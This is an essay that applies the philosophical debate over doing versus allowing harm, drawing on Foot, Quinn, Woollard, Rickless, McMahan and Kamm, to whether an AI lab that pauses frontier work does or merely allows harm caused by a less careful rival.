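# Does a Safety-Focused AI Lab That Pauses Allow or Enable Catastrophe by Reckless Rivals?

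## The question, and the difference between doing and allowing harm

Frontier work is the training and development of the most capable AI models. Some of the few companies that do it argue that safety is a reason to continue, because less careful competitors would carry on if they stopped. A pause is a developer's decision to stop some or all frontier work for a time or until a condition is met, and it is unilateral if no other developer has agreed to stop. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in the February 2026 version of its safety policy that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, acknowledging that competitive pressure keeps any single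 lab from slowing down alone. The petition concerns what a lab would lose by pausing alone, whereas Anthropic is concerned about the harm to everyone else.

That worry rests on a forecast of what rivals would do. But forecasting can't settle the moral question of whether, if a catastrophe followed, the lab that paused would have done harm, allowed it, or done something in between. Philosophers have worked on the general form of this question since the 1960s, mostly with examples about respirators and runaway vehicles.

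Suppose two developers are at the frontier. The careful lab tests its models at length and holds back the ones it cannot make safe, even though this is expensive. The reckless rival does neither unless it has to. The careful lab's leaders believe their work restrains the rival, because customers and officials can see that safer products are possible and the rival has to spend more on safeguards than it would like. But they have come to fear their own models too, and are considering a unilateral pause. Assume for now that they are right about the restraint, and that if they stop, the rival will drop its safeguards and build something that kills a great many people.

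Stopping can be described as letting the rival cause a catastrophe or as removing what held the rival back. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes the lab sound like a bystander who fails to step in, and the second makes it sound like someone who unbolts a guard rail. The choice between them might matter because the lab's own models could also cause a catastrophe, and that would be harm the lab had done. On the common view, doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it. This favors a pause if stopping merely allows harm, but the case for a pause loses that advantage if stopping is itself close to doing harm.

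### The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing

Fiona Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, introduces the common view with two cases. In the first, a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men, Alistair and Bryan, to hospital. On the way she sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a boulder rolling down the hill. If she stops for Charlie, Alistair and Bryan will die. If she drives past, they will live and the boulder will crush him. In the second case, the boulder blocks her road, and she can get through in time only by pushing it at Charlie. If she leaves it where it is, someone will eventually rescue Charlie, but Alistair and Bryan will die.

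In both versions, the choice is between one death and two. Yet most people think she may drive past Charlie but may not push the boulder at him. The usual explanation is a principle called the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, on which a person needs a stronger justification for doing harm than for merely allowing the same harm. On this view, saving two lives justifies letting Charlie die but not killing him.

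This is a claim about justification, and allowing a death can still be as bad as any killing. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, pointed out that a man who starves his child to death is a murderer just as a poisoner is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a comparison from Warren Quinn. Your right that the police stay out of your home is easier to override than your right that other citizens stay out, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Likewise, allowing a death may be easier to justify than causing one, but an unjustified allowing is no better than an unjustified killing. So showing that the careful lab would "only" be allowing a catastrophe would not by itself clear the lab, though it would mean the lab could justify its pause with weaker reasons.

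Woollard thinks that giving up the doctrine would force a drastic revision of ordinary morality. Either we could kill to protect our personal projects, much as we may now refuse to give up those projects to save strangers, or our duty to save strangers would be as strict as our duty not to kill them, and we would have to make constant sacrifices. She grants that the doctrine is still puzzling. If someone suffers a serious harm that would not have happened had I behaved differently, why should it matter whether I did the harm or allowed it? Answering that requires an account of the difference between doing and allowing harm.

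### Foot's four relations to a harmful sequence

The most influential account comes from Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she argues that we can usually pick out the sequence of events that led to a death, as a coroner does when reporting what someone died of, and then ask how a given person was related to that sequence. In her developed view, there are four possible relations. The examples below come from Woollard's *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008), which takes the vehicle examples from Jonathan Bennett, a critic of the doctrine.

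| Relation | What the person does | Example | Foot's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Sets the harmful sequence going | A vehicle stands unbraked at the top of a slope. Someone pushes it, and it rolls over a cliff. | Doing |
| Sustaining | Keeps the sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped | A heavy ball is already rolling. Someone gives it the extra momentum it needs to crush a trapped man. | Doing |
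| Enabling | Removes an obstacle that would have stopped the sequence | A vehicle is rolling towards a rock that would halt it. Someone kicks the rock away. | Allowing |
| Forbearing to prevent | Leaves the sequence to run when able to stop it | A vehicle is rolling. Someone could put a rock in its way and does not. | Allowing |

The rival trains and releases its own model, so the careful lab does not initiate the rival's sequence. A company that could have influenced the rival but never did would be forbearing to prevent harm. The lab that stops looks most like the person who kicks the rock away, because it removes a barrier (anything that, while in place, keeps a threat from reaching its victims). On Foot's grouping, stopping therefore counts as enabling harm, which is a way of allowing it.

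The distinction between sustaining and enabling a sequence is a weak point in this account, and the lab's case falls there. In both cases, the sequence would have stopped but for the person's conduct. Woollard proposes that the difference lies in whether that conduct is itself part of the sequence. The push adds momentum to the ball, while the kick adds nothing to the vehicle. But being part of the sequence cannot simply mean supplying energy. In many guns, the trigger releases a catch that holds back a spring, so the shooter physically only removes an obstacle, yet nobody thinks he merely allows the death. A lab that pauses gives its rival no code, chips or money, which makes the pause look more like the kick than the push, but the gun example shows that this is not enough to settle the matter. In 2008, Woollard judged Foot's account promising but incomplete, because it does not explain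 why some conditions belong to a sequence and others only surround it.

On this account, an agent can do harm even if the harm would have happened anyway. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, an assassin named Sassan shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. Sassan has still killed the victim, because the sequence that actually led to the death began with Sassan's shot. By the same reasoning, a lab whose model causes a catastrophe has done that harm, even if a rival was about to release an equally dangerous model.

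### Negative and positive rights

Foot argues in *Killing and Letting Die* that a person's relation to a harmful sequence of events matters because doing and allowing harm usually conflict with different kinds of right. A negative right is a right against interference, with a matching duty to leave the person alone. A positive right is a right to goods or services, with a matching duty to provide them. Doing harm to someone interferes by starting a new sequence, which a negative right forbids. Allowing harm withholds help, to which the victim may or may not have a positive right. Interfering typically requires more justification than withholding help. For instance, we may not take a man's property, but we need not help him keep it, even if his loss would be the same.

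Some positive duties are strict, such as a parent's duty to feed their children, and others are much looser, such as the duty to feed distant strangers. But even the strictest positive duty carries less weight than a negative duty. For example, a parent may not commit murder to feed a starving child.

In 1967, Foot discussed a case close to the lab's, in which a tyrant will torture five people unless we torture one. She argues that we may refuse, because the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to prevent others from injuring them, though she adds that the duty of prevention is "a very strict duty indeed". A careful lab that feared its own models could likewise argue that its duty not to cause a catastrophe is stricter than its duty to stop the rival from causing one. Its critics could reply that the duty to stop the rival is still very strict. They could also ask whether "preventing"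 is the right word for keeping a restraint that is already in place. The people this restraint protects might have a claim that the lab not remove it, which would be more like a negative right.

### What the distinction does not depend on

Foot held that the distinction between action and inaction is different from the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, so a lab that takes a step has not necessarily done the harm that follows. In her example, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance does nothing on the night, yet he spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Turning off a respirator is an action, but she thought it morally indistinguishable from allowing the patient to die. If somebody had to switch the respirator on each morning, a doctor could end the treatment by not switching it on, and Foot saw no reason why that should change the moral problem.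 A lab could pause through action, by shutting down a training run that is under way, or through inaction, by finishing the run and never starting the next. If Foot is right, that difference alone should not decide whether the lab has done harm.

Whether someone intends a harm is also separate from whether they do it or allow it. A driver can kill someone by accident, and a man who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's money has intentionally allowed a death. The careful lab does not want a catastrophe, which counts in favour of the people who run it, but this doesn't settle whether they do harm or allow it.

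A lab that makes a catastrophe more likely, without making it certain, can still count as doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals. When he dies, she has killed him, even though there was a 20 per cent chance that the poison would not. Conversely, the only person who could water a plant guarantees its death by not watering it, but still only allows it to die. Woollard notes a complication when the outcome is uncertain, as when a rock has an even chance of killing a man and someone makes it certain that it will. In most such cases, she thinks, that person has done harm, but the verdict depends partly on whether he made the outcome certain himself or only stopped something else from making it uncertain. The careful lab's influence is most plausibly something that kept the outcome uncertain, so a pause that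 removes it would be the second kind of case, which Woollard's note leaves unclassified.

People's moral judgment of what someone did shouldn't affect whether they class it as doing or allowing harm either, but experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, suggest that it does. Someone who already thinks a pause is irresponsible may therefore class it as doing harm, then cite that classification as proof that the pause is irresponsible.

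### Why ending protection is a hard case

A benefactor has set up a standing payment that keeps a starving child alive. She calls her attorney and cancels it, and the child dies. Has she killed the child, or allowed the child to die?

If she had never set up the payment, she would plainly have allowed the death. The same goes for a benefactor who sent a cheque every month and then skipped one. The cancelled payment seems to differ from the unwritten cheque only in how the bank arranges things, and it would be odd if that made one woman a killer and the other not. But cancelling the payment also looks like doing harm, because if she had done nothing, the money would have arrived and the child would have eaten.

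The leading accounts disagree about this case. For Quinn, a person does harm when her most direct contribution to it is an action, so cancelling the payment counts as doing harm. He suggested that his account might need special amendments for cases of withdrawing aid, but he never supplied them. For Foot, the benefactor allows the death, because she removes an obstacle to a sequence of events that she did not start. Woollard agrees with Foot about payments like this one. She thinks that the difference between action and inaction also has some moral weight, and that this is why people hesitate to say that someone who actively withdraws aid merely allows harm.

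The careful lab's restraining influence on its rival resembles the payment in that the lab supplies it from its own resources, but the two differ in ways that could push the verdict in either direction. Some of the lab's influence might outlast its frontier work, whereas the payment stops as soon as she cancels it. Some of the lab's protection may also still be in preparation, while the payment is already feeding the child. Finally, the rival is an intervening agent, meaning that its own free choice stands between the lab's conduct and the harm, and the child's hunger involves no such choice.

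Philosophers call removals of protection safety-net cases, after the example of someone taking away a net from under a falling person. Their disagreements about these cases lead to four views of what the careful lab does when it stops. Samuel Rickless, building on the usual reading of Foot, treats removing a barrier as merely allowing harm. Jeff McMahan thinks the answer depends on who supplied the protection, whether it is self-sustaining (it keeps working without further effort from the supplier) and whether it is operative (it is already holding back the threat). Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry with Gerhard Øverland put removing protection in a separate category from standard doings and standard allowings. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its outcomes, deny that doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it, and would have the lab ask only which choice leads to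 less harm.

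## The view that stopping merely allows the harm

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, describes a man who has always refuelled his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. He has never promised to do so, but he means to carry on. Then five other friends, just as close to him and just as needy, face an emergency far away. He can save them only by leaving at once, so he goes, and his neighbour freezes to death. Quinn takes it to be clear that the man allows his neighbour to die and does not kill him.

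This case resembles a pause more closely than the cancelled payment does. The payment would have kept arriving if the benefactor had done nothing, whereas the man has to keep bringing fuel to the furnace. Much of what a careful lab might do to restrain a rival also takes continued effort. If customers and officials expect safeguards because the careful lab keeps releasing capable models that have them, they will expect less once those models are out of date, and the lab's influence would fade without anyone removing it.

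The man leaves to save five people, though, while the careful lab would stop because its own models might kill people. Suppose instead that the furnace has begun to leak, and that each time he lights it he risks poisoning the whole street, including his neighbour. That is closer to the lab's position, and it seems to make stopping easier to justify, since by carrying on he would risk doing harm himself. Whether he should stop still depends on the odds. If the leak is slight and the cold is certain to kill, he should probably keep lighting the furnace.

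### Quinn's test

Quinn sorts such cases by the person's most direct contribution to the harm, since people often contribute in several ways at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one contribution is more direct than another if the other helps to explain the harm only by explaining the first. The mountain rescue worker who drives past Charlie does act, but her driving explains his death only by explaining why she did not free him. Her most direct contribution is therefore an inaction, and she allows him to die. The man's journey likewise explains his neighbour's death only by explaining why nobody refuelled the furnace.

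A pause also involves actions, such as the board voting, managers telling the staff, and engineers moving to other projects. If these actions contribute to a catastrophe only by stopping the lab from training more frontier models, then the lab's most direct contribution is that it does not train them, and on Quinn's test it allows the catastrophe.

The verdict changes if the lab dismantles a safeguard. For example, the lab might also run a service that screens the rival's models for dangerous uses, and delete it on the day it pauses. The deletion would then be the lab's most direct contribution to the harm, because it leads to the harm without any further failure to act by the lab. Deleting something is an action, so the lab does harm on Quinn's test, without the amendments he never supplied. The same pause could therefore include some harm that the lab does and some that it allows.

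The test depends on telling actions from inactions, and Quinn says little about how to do that. Bennett asked, in effect, why pushing the boulder should not count as failing to leave it where it is. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard suggests fixing this by asking whether the relevant fact about the agent would still hold if the agent had never existed. If the assassin Sassan had never existed, he would not have pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. He still would not have stopped the second assassin, so not stopping him is an inaction. By the same check, training no models next year is an inaction, because a lab that had never existed would also train none, while deleting a screening service is an action.

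Quinn also thought that a person can sometimes kill by inaction. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save some drowning people, and you see a man tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run him over because you want it to take you to the others. Quinn held that the train then acts on your behalf and that you have killed the man. It would be different if you had some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it. The careful lab does not kill in this way, because it has no use for the rival's programme and would be glad if a government halted it. That would be less clear if the lab had bought a stake in its rival before pausing and was counting on the rival's next release for its profits.

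The test has some awkward results. The rival might drop its safeguards the day it hears of the pause, long before anyone notices a lack of new models. Because the announcement would then contribute directly to the harm, the test would count an announced pause as doing harm but a secret one as only allowing it. The test would also treat shutting down a training run differently from never starting the next one. Neither difference seems to matter that much. Foot's account better supports the view that a pause merely allows harm, since she thought that little depended on whether a person acted.

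### Whether the rival's programme is independent

Quinn offered the furnace case as a problem for Foot's view that allowing harm means letting an existing threat run its course. The neighbour was not freezing before the man left, so there seems to have been no existing threat. Quinn suggested that if the neighbour was in any danger, part of that danger was the possibility that the man would fail to come. According to Woollard, Rickless replied in 1997 that there was a threat all along and the man had been holding it off. The weather was getting worse, and the neighbour was vulnerable to cold and could not light the furnace himself.

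Quinn's question also applies to the lab. When the careful lab stops, the rival has not yet built the model that will kill people, and the rival's safeguards are still in place. A critic could say that the public is safe until the pause puts it in danger.

Woollard thinks it is a mistake to look for an earlier threat, because it makes no difference when the threat begins. Suppose the rescue worker knows that a boulder will crush Charlie unless she frees him. If she drives past, she allows his death whether the boulder is already rolling, starts to roll as she passes, or starts several hours later. Foot's account requires the sequence to be "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour. This cannot mean that the agent makes no difference to it, because if the boulder was going to crush Charlie whatever the worker did, it would be odd to say that she allowed it to.

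The verdict on the furnace case is more secure than any theory of why it is correct. Woollard roughly proposes that a sequence is independent of someone if their conduct is linked to the harm only through something absent, such as an action they did not take or a resource of theirs that they did not supply. In the furnace case, the neighbour dies for lack of the man's help, and the man adds nothing to the cold. Quinn had already warned about this kind of reply that if we simply stipulate that every death from lack of help continues some earlier sequence, we again rely on the difference between action and inaction, which Foot wanted to do without.

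Under Woollard's proposal, the careful lab allows the catastrophe as long as the rival has its own programme. The reckless rival is already training frontier models with its own staff and money, and already wants to spend less on safeguards, so the pause contributes only the careful lab's absence. It would be harder to call the threat independent of the lab if the rival had no frontier programme or plans for one, and started one only to win the customers the lab left behind, because that company posed no threat until the lab left. And if the careful lab sold the company its spare chips, or if its own earlier work had set off the race, it would be linked to the harm through things it had supplied.

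### The Equivalence Hypothesis

In *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, Rickless defends the Equivalence Hypothesis, the claim that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. On this view, taking a barrier away is no worse than never putting one up, other things being equal. Because the claim is about moral status, it would cover the lab even if enabling were not a kind of allowing. If Rickless is right, any reason that would have justified a careful developer in staying out of frontier work would, other things being equal, also justify an existing developer in leaving, even if the rival went on to cause the same catastrophe in both cases.

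Rickless's Hospital case supports the hypothesis. A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator he needs to survive. Five more patients arrive who will die without the machine, so she disconnects him to save them. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists this among the cases that seem clearly to be merely allowing harm.

We can compare this case with two of Foot's examples. In the first, one patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug and five others need a fifth of it each. We may give the drug to the five and let the one die. In the second, five patients need organs, and we may not cut up a sixth person to provide them, although the choice is again between one life and five. If the doctor may disconnect her first patient to save the five, disconnecting him seems to be more like withholding the drug than taking the organs, as the Equivalence Hypothesis predicts.

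Some would judge the doctor more harshly. McGee and Carter, in *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent*, point out that the idea that withdrawal is equivalent to withholding gained support from cases where the treatment no longer helped the patient. They do not think the equivalence always holds when a patient still benefits and is competing with someone else for the same resource, as the first patient in Hospital is. If the doctor could have refused him the respirator but may not take it back, a lab that was free to stay out of frontier work might not be as free to leave it. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, also rejects the equivalence, citing self-defence and people's reasonable reliance on a barrier staying in place.

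Rickless also has to deal with the Gallows case, which seems to be a plain counterexample. An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck. Someone pulls the lever, the trapdoor opens, and the man hangs. All the lever did was remove the floor, which was a barrier to his death, yet whoever pulled it clearly killed him. Rickless agrees that this is killing but denies that it is enabling. No threatening sequence was under way while the man stood there, so the person who pulled the lever started one. (He treats cases in which an enemy removes a safety net differently, arguing that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment.)

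This answer is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with what Rickless says about the furnace. Gravity and the noose were there before anyone pulled the lever, just as the winter and the neighbour's frailty were there before the man left. If background conditions can add up to a threat in the furnace case, it is unclear why they can't on the gallows. Rickless could reply that the neighbour's situation was getting worse by itself, because the fuel was burning down and the weather was turning, whereas the man on the gallows would have stayed unharmed until somebody touched the lever. The difference would then be whether the danger develops unless somebody keeps working to stop it.

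If that is the right way to keep both verdicts, the lab's case depends on what the rival is like. A rival is like the winter if it is always looking for safeguards to cut and the careful lab has to keep countering it with new work. But a rival might instead have settled into safe habits that it would have kept indefinitely if the careful lab had not disrupted them. The careful lab would then find it hard to claim that it had merely let an existing threat through.

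### What the public would lose

Frances Kamm asks what makes letting die easier to justify than killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she thinks every case of letting die has two properties. The victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and the alternative involves interfering with the agent. These properties matter because the victim has a stronger claim against the agent to what he has independently of the agent's current efforts than to what depends on them. Kamm adds that some killings also have both properties, and that these are morally equivalent to letting die. If she is right, a defender of the pause can concede that pausing counts as doing harm and still argue that it is no harder to justify than allowing harm.

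An example from Judith Jarvis Thomson has both properties. Someone has connected a dangerously ill patient to another person's body without that person's consent, and the connection keeps the patient alive. Foot grants that if this person detached himself, we could say he killed the patient, but she thinks what matters is that he would be allowing a fatal sequence to take its course. In Kamm's terms, the patient would lose only the life he was getting from the other person's body, and that person would otherwise go on being used.

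The public's position partly fits Kamm's first property. If the reckless rival keeps its safeguards only because the careful lab is still working, then people lose only the protection that the lab was providing when it paused. But the lab's earlier work might also have helped produce a law or testing standard that binds the rival without the lab's continued involvement. An ordinary pause would leave that protection in place, whereas a lab that campaigned to repeal the law as it left would be taking away something the public already had.

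The fit can also fail in a less obvious way. Officials might have put off regulating the rival because they expected the careful lab to keep it in check. In that case, the lab's help has displaced protection from someone else, and when the lab stops, people are worse off than if it had never helped. The furnace case would also look different if the neighbour's daughter had been ready to refuel the furnace but had moved away because the man always did it.

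Kamm's second property concerns the burden on the agent. Quinn's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing gives a reason to care about it. He argues that if others could injure or kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than that person would lose, the person's body would not really be his own and would seem to belong to the community. Woollard extends the argument to belongings, which are not really ours if others' needs always determine how we must use them. Requiring a lab to continue frontier work would dictate how it used its staff, computers and money. But a company has no body to protect, and if frontier work is profitable, requiring the lab to continue looks less like the demand in Thomson's patient case and more like requiring a shopkeeper to stay open.

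One could object that forbidding people to kill also interferes with them. Kamm answers that this interference is defensive, because the killer would otherwise impose on the victim first, whereas someone who lets another die need not have threatened anyone. The careful lab can use this answer only to the extent that it did not help create the threat it now declines to hold back.

A duty to continue would require the careful lab's leaders, who fear their own models, to risk causing a catastrophe in order to prevent the rival from causing one. That risk is the heaviest part of the burden, and a profitable business would not offset it. Duties to help do not normally extend to endangering others, which is why the rescue worker may not push the boulder at Charlie to save her two patients. But she would know that she was killing him, while the lab only fears that its models would kill. If that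 risk were small enough, and the rival's catastrophe likely enough without the lab, the lab could no longer use the comparison with Charlie to excuse stopping.

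## The view that it depends on who supplied the protection and whether it lasts unaided

A man trapped at the top of a burning building jumps. A firefighter places a self-standing net where it will catch him, then hurries off to help elsewhere. While the man is falling, an enemy of his pulls the net away, and he dies. In another version, the firefighter himself moves the net to catch two other people falling from a different building, and the man dies.

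Jeff McMahan used this pair of cases in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). He thinks the enemy kills the man and the firefighter lets him die, though both take away the same net. He draws the same contrast between an enemy who creeps into a hospital to switch off a patient's respirator and a doctor who switches it off with official approval. If he is right, removing a barrier is sometimes killing and sometimes letting die, which contradicts both Rickless and Quinn's unamended test.

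### McMahan's rule

According to McMahan, removing a barrier merely allows harm if and only if the person who removes it also supplied it, and the barrier is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. His reasoning is that this person was still helping and has stopped. If someone else supplied the barrier, or it already works and needs nothing more, the victim would be safe without further help from the person who removes it, so McMahan counts the removal as doing harm.

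The enemy does harm because he did not supply the net. The firefighter supplied it, and although it stays up without him, it is not yet operative because it has not yet caught anyone. McMahan applies the same condition to an example from Jonathan Bennett. Your accountant misunderstands you and is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save the people of a remote village. You phone and stop him. The money would have reached the villagers without any effort from you, but it had not yet begun to feed anyone, so you allow them to die.

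Someone who removes protection he supplied may still be doing harm rather than allowing it. Suppose a builder repairs a village's flood wall for free, then takes his bricks back years later. On McMahan's rule he does harm, because the wall was already holding back the river and needed nothing more from him, even though the villagers would have had no wall without him. On Rickless's view, taking the wall away would be no worse than never having repaired it, other things being equal.

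McMahan allows that people can act as a team or on each other's behalf, so a second firefighter could move the net and it would count the same way. If an outsider moved it, it would not. Oddly, this means that a careful lab that stops of its own accord may only be withdrawing its own aid, while a government that orders it to stop does harm, because the government removes protection that someone else supplied. One could reply that the government acts for the people the lab protects, who are entitled to give up their own protection. That is a fair reply for the country's own citizens, but the government does not act for everyone else whom the rival might kill.

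### Whether malice explains the difference

The enemy wants the man dead and the firefighter wants to save lives, so perhaps we are reacting to their motives. Rickless argues that we call the enemy's act killing because of his malice, and that without it we would see the act as equivalent to allowing harm. In his example, a passer-by takes the net from under one person to save five, and Rickless thinks the passer-by merely allows the one to die. We might also call the firefighter's act "letting die" only because we admire him, and people who admire a lab for pausing could make the same mistake.

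In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard compares two cases. In both, a private citizen needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in another burning building, so he takes the one beneath the falling man. Woollard thinks he merely allows harm, and may do so, if the net is his own, but does harm, and may not, if it belongs to the falling man.

This pair of cases answers the charge about malice well, but it supports a slightly different rule from McMahan's, because it varies who owns the net rather than who put it there. It also doesn't address Rickless's case, in which a passer-by takes a net that belongs to neither himself nor the victim and uses it to save five people. Saving them might excuse him even if he does harm.

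### Whose protection it is

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, uses ownership to decide whether someone who removes a barrier does harm or merely allows it. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car stands in its path. Bob has been bitten by a poisonous snake and must get to hospital, so he drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. Bob merely allows Victor's death if the car is his own, but he does harm if it is Victor's.

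She explains the difference by developing Foot's account. Bob's driving matters to Victor's death only because it left nothing in the boulder's way. If the boulder had been too big for a car to stop, his driving would have made no difference. The absence of a barrier is normally a background condition to a harmful sequence, not part of it, so the same is normally true of anything that matters only by producing that absence. But if the barrier was Victor's own, he has lost protection he had provided for himself, and Woollard counts that loss as part of the sequence. For the same reason, someone who removes a skydiver's parachute before the jump does harm.

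Woollard also answers the gun example, in which a man who fires his own gun might seem only to withdraw a barrier of his own. She replies that the catch holding back the spring also keeps it under pressure, and without that pressure there would be no threat. The catch is therefore part of what kills the victim, and we are not free to withdraw our protection against a threat that our own belongings pose. Similarly, if a lab that already had dangerous models paused and dismissed the staff who kept them under control, and one of the models then caused a catastrophe, the lab could not claim that it had only stopped protecting the public.

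Woollard tests McMahan's conditions by changing the village example. Interest from your bank account goes to the village every month, and the villagers have lived on it for over a year. The aid is already operative and needs no further effort from you, so on a literal reading of McMahan's rule, you would do harm by withdrawing the money. Woollard thinks you would only allow harm, because the aid continues to use what is yours, though you may owe the villagers notice. What counts as yours is a moral question that the law does not always settle. In her sense, a rented car belongs to the driver during the rental, even though he may not sell it.

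Woollard's reason for giving ownership this role builds on Quinn's argument about what makes a person's body their own. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's argument does not show why the line should fall between doing and allowing harm, because stricter rights over the upper half of the body would also give people some say over themselves. Woollard replies that other people can intrude on what is yours by damaging it or by having their needs determine how you use it, and that it belongs to you only if you have some protection against both. The rule against doing harm protects you from the damage, and the permission to allow harm protects you from the demands. If allowing harm were forbidden just as strictly, you would have authority over other people's bodies, because they would have to use their bodies to keep yours safe.

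The protection has limits. You may have to drive someone with a heart attack to hospital even if it ruins your car, and we have less authority over our possessions than over our bodies. In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's later book, Blair (2015) reports that Woollard also thinks we must make large one-off sacrifices for strangers in emergencies that involve us personally, but only moderate regular contributions towards continuing needs. By that standard, the careful lab might have to spend heavily on an orderly handover before it stopped. A duty to keep its staff and computers at the frontier until the rival reformed would be much harder to defend, because it could last for years and leave the lab little say over how to use them.

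### What a complete stop would remove

Suppose the careful lab ends all its frontier work, including the related safety research. Setting aside whether the lab's protections actually restrain anyone, we can ask how each account would classify their loss.

The lab's technical lead is the easiest case. While the lab is ahead, the rival has to compete with a safer product. The lab created that lead and has to keep building better models to maintain it, so on McMahan's rule a lab that stops allows the harm. Woollard's account implies the same, because the lead comes from the lab's own computers and its staff's work.

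Some of the lab's safety research will be unfinished. A reliable test for dangerous behaviour that still needs a year of the lab's work is not yet operative, like the money that the accountant was about to sign away. Other research may already be protecting people, for example if the lab's staff regularly examine the rival's models and report faults, but that protection lasts only as long as they keep examining new models. The lab allows harm in both cases, though it may owe notice to a regulator that has planned around the examinations, as the owner of the bank account may owe the villagers.

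If a rival filters dangerous requests with a technique that the careful lab published, the filter keeps working after the lab pauses, so there is no removal of protection to classify as allowing or enabling harm. The technique may fail on later models, but a lab that does not update it only allows the resulting harm.

The two accounts could give different verdicts if the lab had patented the technique, licensed it to the rival for free, and then cancelled the licence. On a literal reading of McMahan's rule, the lab does harm, because the protection it supplied was already working and needed nothing more from the lab. On Woollard's account, the verdict depends on who owned the technique. If the lab had dedicated it to public use, the lab would be taking back something that belonged to the public, and would do harm. If the licence let the lab cancel at any time, the technique was still the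 lab's, and the lab would merely allow harm.

Laws that the lab helped to pass would also survive the pause, but part of a law might still depend on the lab. For example, if a law required every developer to match the best safeguards in use, the standard might drop once the most careful developer paused. That part of the protection needs the lab's continued work, so a lab that pauses allows its loss. If the lab instead got the law repealed, both accounts would count that as doing harm, because the legislature supplied the law and the lab does not own it, unless the legislators' own choice to repeal it changes the verdict.

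### Whether the public has a claim on the lab's work

These verdicts assume that the lab's work belongs to the lab. On Woollard's test, as Blair states it, a barrier counts as the victim's if it belongs to him, if a third party who owns it has authorised it to protect him, or if he has a "non-need based claim" to it. The public does not gain such a claim to the careful lab's protection just by needing it badly, though a charter, a promise or public money might give the public one.

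A charter that commits a company to the public good sets a goal for its directors, but it need not give the public a right to any particular piece of research. A charter that put safety first might even require the lab to pause. The public's claim would be stronger if the charter placed certain safety tools in trust for the public. A lab that then deleted those tools would do harm by destroying something that was not simply its own.

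Whether a lab does harm or allows it by breaking a promise depends on whether it has already handed something over. Suppose a lab lends a public testing body some computers for three years but takes them back after one. In Woollard's sense, the computers belong to the testing body for those three years, just as a rented car belongs to its driver, so if the testing body was using them to protect the public, taking them back would count as doing harm. If the lab instead promises to continue its research for three years, the public does not yet have anything for the lab to take away. Breaking that promise would wrong the people the lab had made it to, but the lab would still be allowing harm, as a parent does by failing to feed a child, even though the parent breaks a strict duty to provide.

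Woollard's later account might support a different verdict. According to Blair, she says a failure to act can be part of the harmful sequence if it goes against what we normally take for granted. This explains why Foot's actor spoils the performance by not turning up. If everyone has come to take the careful lab's work for granted, pausing that work might also count as doing harm.

Blair doubts that expectations can make this difference. In one of Woollard's cases, a woman fed up with car thieves removes her own brake cable, and a thief steals the car, crashes and dies. The woman seems to have done harm, and Woollard's account explains this by saying that we expect cars to have brake cables. Blair then imagines a place where owners often remove their brake cables and thieves know it. A missing cable is no surprise there, so the account seems to imply that the woman merely allows the death,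 although she has done the same thing. By the same reasoning, the first AI lab to pause might do harm while the tenth merely allowed it. That is hard to accept, and the public's expectations seem a better reason for a lab to give notice than for changing whether its pause counts as doing or allowing harm.

If a lab received public money, who supplied the protection depends on what the money paid for. A general subsidy does not make a company's work public property. But if a government paid for a particular monitoring service to protect the public, the government arguably supplied that service, even if the lab ran it. Deleting the service would then count as doing harm under McMahan's rule, because the lab would be removing someone else's protection, and under Woollard's account, because the service's owner had meant it to protect the public.

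Any such claim would mean that the lab needed stronger reasons to end that particular protection. It would not necessarily require the lab to keep training frontier models, since the lab might be able to hand the monitoring service to someone else and stop everything else. If the service could not run without new frontier models, the claim would conflict with the public's interest in not being killed by those models. Paying for a safeguard probably does not give a government the right to demand that a lab keep endangering people to supply it.

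### Whether the classification is already a moral judgement

Both accounts depend on whose resources a protection uses. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), a review essay on McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing*, objects that this makes his account circular, because a classification that already contains a moral judgement cannot support that judgement. McMahan warns that people who say a mother kills her baby by not feeding it let their disapproval affect their description of the case. But he also says that aid that needs no further action can still fail to be self-sustaining if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". According to the essay, these are simply resources the provider may rightfully use, so McMahan ends up calling a withdrawal "letting die" because he thinks it permissible.

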